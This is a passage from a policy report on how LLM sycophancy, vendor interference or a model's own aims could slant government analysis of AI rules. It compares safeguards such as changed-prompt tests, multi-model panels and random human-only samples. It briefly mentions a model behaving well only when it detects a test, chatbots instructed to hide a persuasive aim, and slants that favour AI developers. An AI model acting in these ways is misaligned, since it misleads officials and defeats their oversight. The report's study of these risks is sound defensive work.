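| Quality | Blind ratings, with the same length limit for everyone, and a count of factual errors | Work without AI is clearly worse |
| Time | Timesheets that include all checking | The extra hours exceed what the authority can staff |
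| Reassurance | Slants that outside reviewers find with and without the label | Reviewers find far fewer when they see the label |

The length limit matters because raters tend to reward length. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters gave higher scores to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

The pilot would probably make every method look better than it is. Analysts who know that someone may have planted a slant will look harder than they would in ordinary work, and the planted slants will be limited to those the outside team could think of. The team could instruct an LLM to favour developers and have it prepare some of the files, since its slants may be subtler. The team should also repeat the AI condition whenever the regulator changes models, because a result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

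## Cheaper safeguards compared with a human-only restriction

A regulator writing an AI rule can't wait for the results of a pilot. If it also lacks the staff to reserve any stage for people, it needs safeguards that let analysts use AI while limiting the damage from slanted analysis. Each safeguard works better against some causes of slant than others. These causes include accidents in training, interference by a vendor, a model's own aims, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

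### One question, two answers

Guidance often advises officials to tell a chatbot whom a briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, tested whether such details change the advice. In some cases, changing a minister's name reversed the policy that the chatbot presented as based on the best available evidence, according to the group's *Summary* of the work.

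AlgorithmWatch's full study, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, uses an example about AI regulation. An analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing asks a chatbot for replies to two emails. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, worries that dominant companies will entrench their power without robust rules, while the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, worries about compliance costs. Both ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The chatbot tells Esken's office that the evidence favours strong regulation and Merz's office that it favours caution, both times with medium confidence.

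The name alone may not have caused the reversal, because the emails also differed in their stated worries and the prompt told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch also found cases where similar changes had no effect, and it did not measure how often reversals occur. Still, a ministry's analyst could easily write such a prompt and would normally see only one of the two answers.

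### Disclosure, a named person and the CRAFT principles

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, which three researchers at Stellenbosch University wrote for policymakers, combines several of the common safeguards. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Rigour means checking an LLM's output against original sources. Accountability means a named person answers for each decision the LLM contributed to. Fairness means looking for groups and views the model under-represents.

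Transparency means disclosing an LLM's use in proportion to its role. An analyst who had an LLM correct her grammar might say so in one line, while one who had it choose the studies would list the tool, the prompts and how she used the answers. The researchers' own disclosure is a fair model. They state that an LLM helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text and drafted the summary table.

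Knowing that AI was involved seems to do little to protect readers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. When the notice also included the chatbot's instructions, such as the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, so they learned little from the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels also failed to make written policy messages less persuasive, even though readers had less reason to suspect that AI wrote them.

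A ministry should therefore publish its prompts as well as disclose its use of AI. Readers could then discount an analysis that began with a request for reasons to drop the rule. But the ministry can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about, so disclosure doesn't remove accidental slant or a vendor's secret changes.

Disclosure also depends on what officials count as AI use. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

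Naming a responsible person does more, provided the person has a specific task. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, the AlgorithmWatch guidelines by Helming and Marsh (June 2026), requires an owner who uses the chatbot and a second person who checks how she used it. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and which other framings of the issue she considered. If the record doesn't satisfy the checker, the owner has to do more work. In the guidelines' worked example, an official lists the people affected and the main trade-offs before opening the chatbot, much as under a sequence rule.

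This procedure can catch slant from any cause, because the owner has to look for other framings regardless of why the chatbot omitted them. It fails when both the owner and the checker are in a hurry, since the checker can meet the formal requirement by skimming the record and signing it. Nobody appears to have tested how often the procedure changes a recommendation.

Control, the most demanding of the CRAFT principles, requires an institution to keep the capacity to do the work without the model, and to choose its model, data and infrastructure deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults. The researchers worry about the loss of skills and about suppliers changing their terms without notice. Control also matters in AI policy because a ministry that can't work without its LLM can't stop using it when it suspects a slant.

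CRAFT doesn't say how an office would show that it still has this capacity. The yearly human-only assessment suggested earlier for maintaining skills would be one way to show it, if the office recorded how long the assessment took. Monaco will soon have reason to try this, since Brodie (2026), in *AI assistant planned for every government employee in Monaco by 2027*, reports that all its public employees should get a dedicated assistant. CRAFT also discusses bias mainly in terms of under-represented people and countries, so an office could follow its fairness principle carefully without ever asking whether the model favours AI companies.

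### Changing one detail

An analyst can test for slant directly with a changed-prompt check. She asks the same question several times in fresh conversations, changes one detail that shouldn't matter, and compares the answers. For the incident rule, she could change the minister's party, an AI company's name, or the organisation behind an argument.

She needs several runs of each version because an LLM's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose she runs each version ten times, and the LLM recommends mandatory reporting eight times for one minister and twice for the other. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, whereas a split of six to four could easily be due to chance.

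Anyone using an LLM to evaluate public comments should test whether the organisation's name affects the ratings. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises an experiment that gave models identical arguments under different names. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about US AI policy 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, a student group, and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.72 and 0.74 under the same two names. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered its scores on both arguments, so the effect depended on which group made which argument. Loi favours the explanation that the model marks down an argument when people wouldn't expect the named group to make it, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

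Hiding every commenter's name would go too far, as Loi points out, because who makes a claim can be evidence about it. An AI company's concession that incident reporting would be cheap, for example, counts for more than the same claim from a campaigner. The analyst could have the LLM assess the argument without the name, then decide for herself how much the name should count.

Comparing an LLM's answers to altered prompts works well for detecting sycophancy and favouritism that depends on a name, but it can't reveal a slant that stays constant. For example, if the LLM leaves out a public register of incidents whichever minister the prompt names, the comparison won't expose the omission. Like other bias tests, this one may also fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

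### Models from several makers

Consulting models from competing companies is a sensible precaution against one vendor's slant, but it protects much less against a slant all the models share, such as their overestimates of salaries for AI jobs.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of models adds over a single model. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, whereas the comparable figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

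A little algebra shows why buying from another company helps so little. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If each model accepts 25% of false claims (*p*) and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.36, both models accept 13% of false claims. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this only to 11%, while halving *p* instead reduces it to 5.5%. The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal states, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

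These tests suggest how to use several models, though they used questions with a right answer, and slant in a policy analysis may behave differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote discarded some right answers, so an analyst should collect every option and objection that any of the models offers, and herself examine those that few of them offer. The case for using a mixture of models is stronger for calculations, since *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found that five models' failures overlapped only partly.

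### Publicly controlled models

A government can reduce a vendor's influence by running a model that the vendor doesn't control. Switzerland has gone furthest towards openness with Apertus, whose training data and code anyone can inspect. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026), the public institutions that develop it, released version 1.5 in July and say that it isn't meant to compete with the leading commercial models. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports one specialist's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. An impact assessment needs answers that stick to the available sources, and a Zurich agency that tested the new version found that it still lagged commercial models in this respect.

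Full openness makes a hidden instruction from a vendor much less likely, but it doesn't make a model neutral. Apertus learned from human writing, and Swissinfo notes that it has biases too. Testing for the relevant biases would take extra work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch evaluation of more than 30 models for government use, scores bias by age, origin, disability and gender, which wouldn't show whether a model is biased against AI rules. A government that has paid for its own model also becomes an AI developer, with its own reasons to prefer lenient rules.

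A single public model can also spread an accidental slant more widely. France plans one sovereign chatbot for about a million state employees (Stanciuc, 2026, *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*). If all the ministries that comment on an AI rule used it, their analyses would vary less, and one ministry would be less likely to catch another's mistake.

A government can adapt an existing open model or buy a dedicated copy of a commercial one, and both are cheaper than training a model from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first option but warns that developers of most open models publish the finished model without full details of its training. An adapted model could therefore keep a slant that nobody can trace. A dedicated copy of a commercial model keeps the vendor's slant, but its version does not change unexpectedly, so earlier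 bias tests still apply.

### Outside challenge and random files

Outsiders can catch a slant, whatever its cause, if they have a reason to look for it. The regulator should ask them for their own proposals before showing them its shortlist. In Helming and Marsh's example, a manager asks experts for proposals first because they might discuss only what is on the shortlist if they saw it beforehand. For the incident rule, the regulator could ask a hospital, a small developer and a consumer group each to name the options it would compare. If two of them mention a public register and the draft doesn't, someone has to explain why it was left out.

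Outside challenge fails when nobody has the time or money to take part, and it may come too late to affect a briefing that only the minister sees. Outsiders may also have consulted the same LLMs. Asking these outsiders to explain their proposals in a meeting without notes reduces that risk.

Human-only analysis of a random sample applies parallel analysis to only some of an office's files. Analysts use AI on every file, and a second team repeats the stage without AI for one file in five, chosen at random. The sample should be chosen after the first team has finished, so that the team can't take special care with those files. This also makes it hard for a vendor or a model to behave well only when someone is checking, because the sampled files are ordinary work.

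The sample needs enough files. If three of an office's ten files in a year have a serious slant, a random sample of two has a 53% chance of including at least one of them. A regulator that writes one AI rule every two years has too few rules to sample, though it could sample briefings or summaries of comments. As with any parallel analysis, one difference between the teams proves little.

### The options compared

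The hours in the table are illustrative and apply to one impact assessment for the incident rule. Reserving the comparison of options for humans adds about 110 hours, 60 for reading and 50 for enforcement. If the office instead samples one file in five, each sampled file needs 190 hours, 140 for a second comparison and 50 for enforcement, which averages 38 hours across all files.

| Safeguard | Protection | Extra hours | Ease of checking | Main failure |
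|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate disclosure | Exposes reliance on AI but removes no slant | 2 | Hard, because staff can leave uses out | Readers notice the label and trust the text anyway |
| Named owner and checker | Some against every cause | 15 | Fairly easy, from the record | The checker signs without looking |
| Models from several makers | Good against one vendor's slant | 10 | Easy, from saved answers | The models share the slant |
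| Changed prompts | Good against sycophancy and favouritism | 10 | Easy, because others can repeat them | Every version omits the same option |
| Publicly controlled model | Good against vendor interference | Few per file, but a large fixed cost | Easier if the training data are open | One accidental slant reaches every office |
| Outside challenge | Good against slants that harm somebody organised | 40 | Easy, if objections and replies are public | Nobody takes part |
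| Human-only random sample | Good against every cause, in the sampled files | 38 on average | Hard, because people may use AI secretly | The slanted file isn't drawn |
| Human-only comparison of options | Good against every cause, at that stage | 110 | Hard, for the same reason | Slant enters at another stage |

An authority that adopted every safeguard except the public model and the human-only restriction would spend about 115 hours per assessment. That is well below the 174 to 355 hours needed to do the whole assessment without AI and enforce the restriction, but slightly more than reserving only the comparison of options for humans would take. Safeguards that each take little time add up, so an authority should choose the few that cover its most likely problems.

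### Three offices

A large regulator has the resources to apply different safeguards to different files. For a rule that would cost AI companies a lot, it should reserve the comparison of options for humans and invite outside proposals, because those companies have the most to gain if the comparison is slanted. It can vary the prompts at the stages where it allows AI. For routine work, it would be enough to have a named owner and let only humans handle one file in five, which would also keep staff able to work without the model.

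A small state with three officials working on AI has fewer choices. Disclosure, an owner with a checker, and changed prompts would take 27 hours per assessment, and one official could check another's work. Building a model for this purpose would be a poor use of money, but running an open one can be practical for narrow tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino is introducing the open model Apertus for translation on its own hardware, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Several small states could share a set of test prompts and take turns producing a human-only comparison. Each turn would take about 4% of a three-official team's time for the year.

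In a legislator's office, sycophancy is probably the biggest danger, since an aide will naturally tell the chatbot which legislator she works for and what he thinks. She can leave out his name and party, ask for the best case on each side of the bill, and ask again as if she worked for an opponent. Then she can call one group that supports the bill and one that opposes it. This might take three hours in total. The legislator should be the named person, because he casts the vote. A central research service can supply human-only analysis of the few bills that matter most.

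### The case for a full restriction

Every safeguard that allows AI depends on somebody guessing correctly where the slant is. Changing a prompt reveals only slants connected to the detail that changes, a second vendor helps only if its model is slanted differently, and an owner can question only the framings she notices. Excluding AI from every stage removes the need to guess because a model's slant then has no stage at which to enter.

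The milder safeguards also depend on officials being able to read an AI's argument and still judge for themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. In three of its four studies, people discussed British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader, and the human persuaders included elite debaters. If AI is more persuasive than practised debaters, a tired official may not be much of a safeguard. However, unlike ordinary analytical tools, the AI systems in these studies were instructed to persuade.

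A full restriction is also easy to explain, and it avoids arguments about which tasks belong to which stage. Its supporters can accept that it is expensive and still argue that AI rules are few and may last for decades, so a few hundred extra hours on each would be justified if the risk is real. The argument is weakest on two points. The restriction can't keep out sources that AI has already shaped, and secret use becomes more tempting as the ban covers more of the working day.

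### The case for no restriction

Opponents of a ban can reply that nobody has shown that AI bias made any AI regulation worse. The measured biases are mostly small, the newest models from the companies concerned favour their makers least, and the people who would replace the models also have biases and career ambitions. Spiro's forecasting study suggests that the models inherited their biases from human writing, in which case a ban would not remove the human biases behind them.

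A restriction will delay work and take up staff time, and its benefits are uncertain. It also prevents analysts from using a tool that might have found an option they missed. Changing the prompts and having outsiders challenge the analysis take a fraction of the time, and they improve the analysis whether or not AI was the problem. AlgorithmWatch and CRAFT both take the risks seriously, but neither calls for a ban.

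This is a good argument against reserving every stage, and it is probably right for most routine files. It is less convincing for the choice of options in a major AI rule, where an omission is hard to notice and the extra reading takes a person less than two weeks. The lack of a proven case is also not very reassuring when almost nobody is looking for one. An authority that decides against any restriction should at least have people redo a random sample of its files without AI, since otherwise it has no way to find out if it was wrong.
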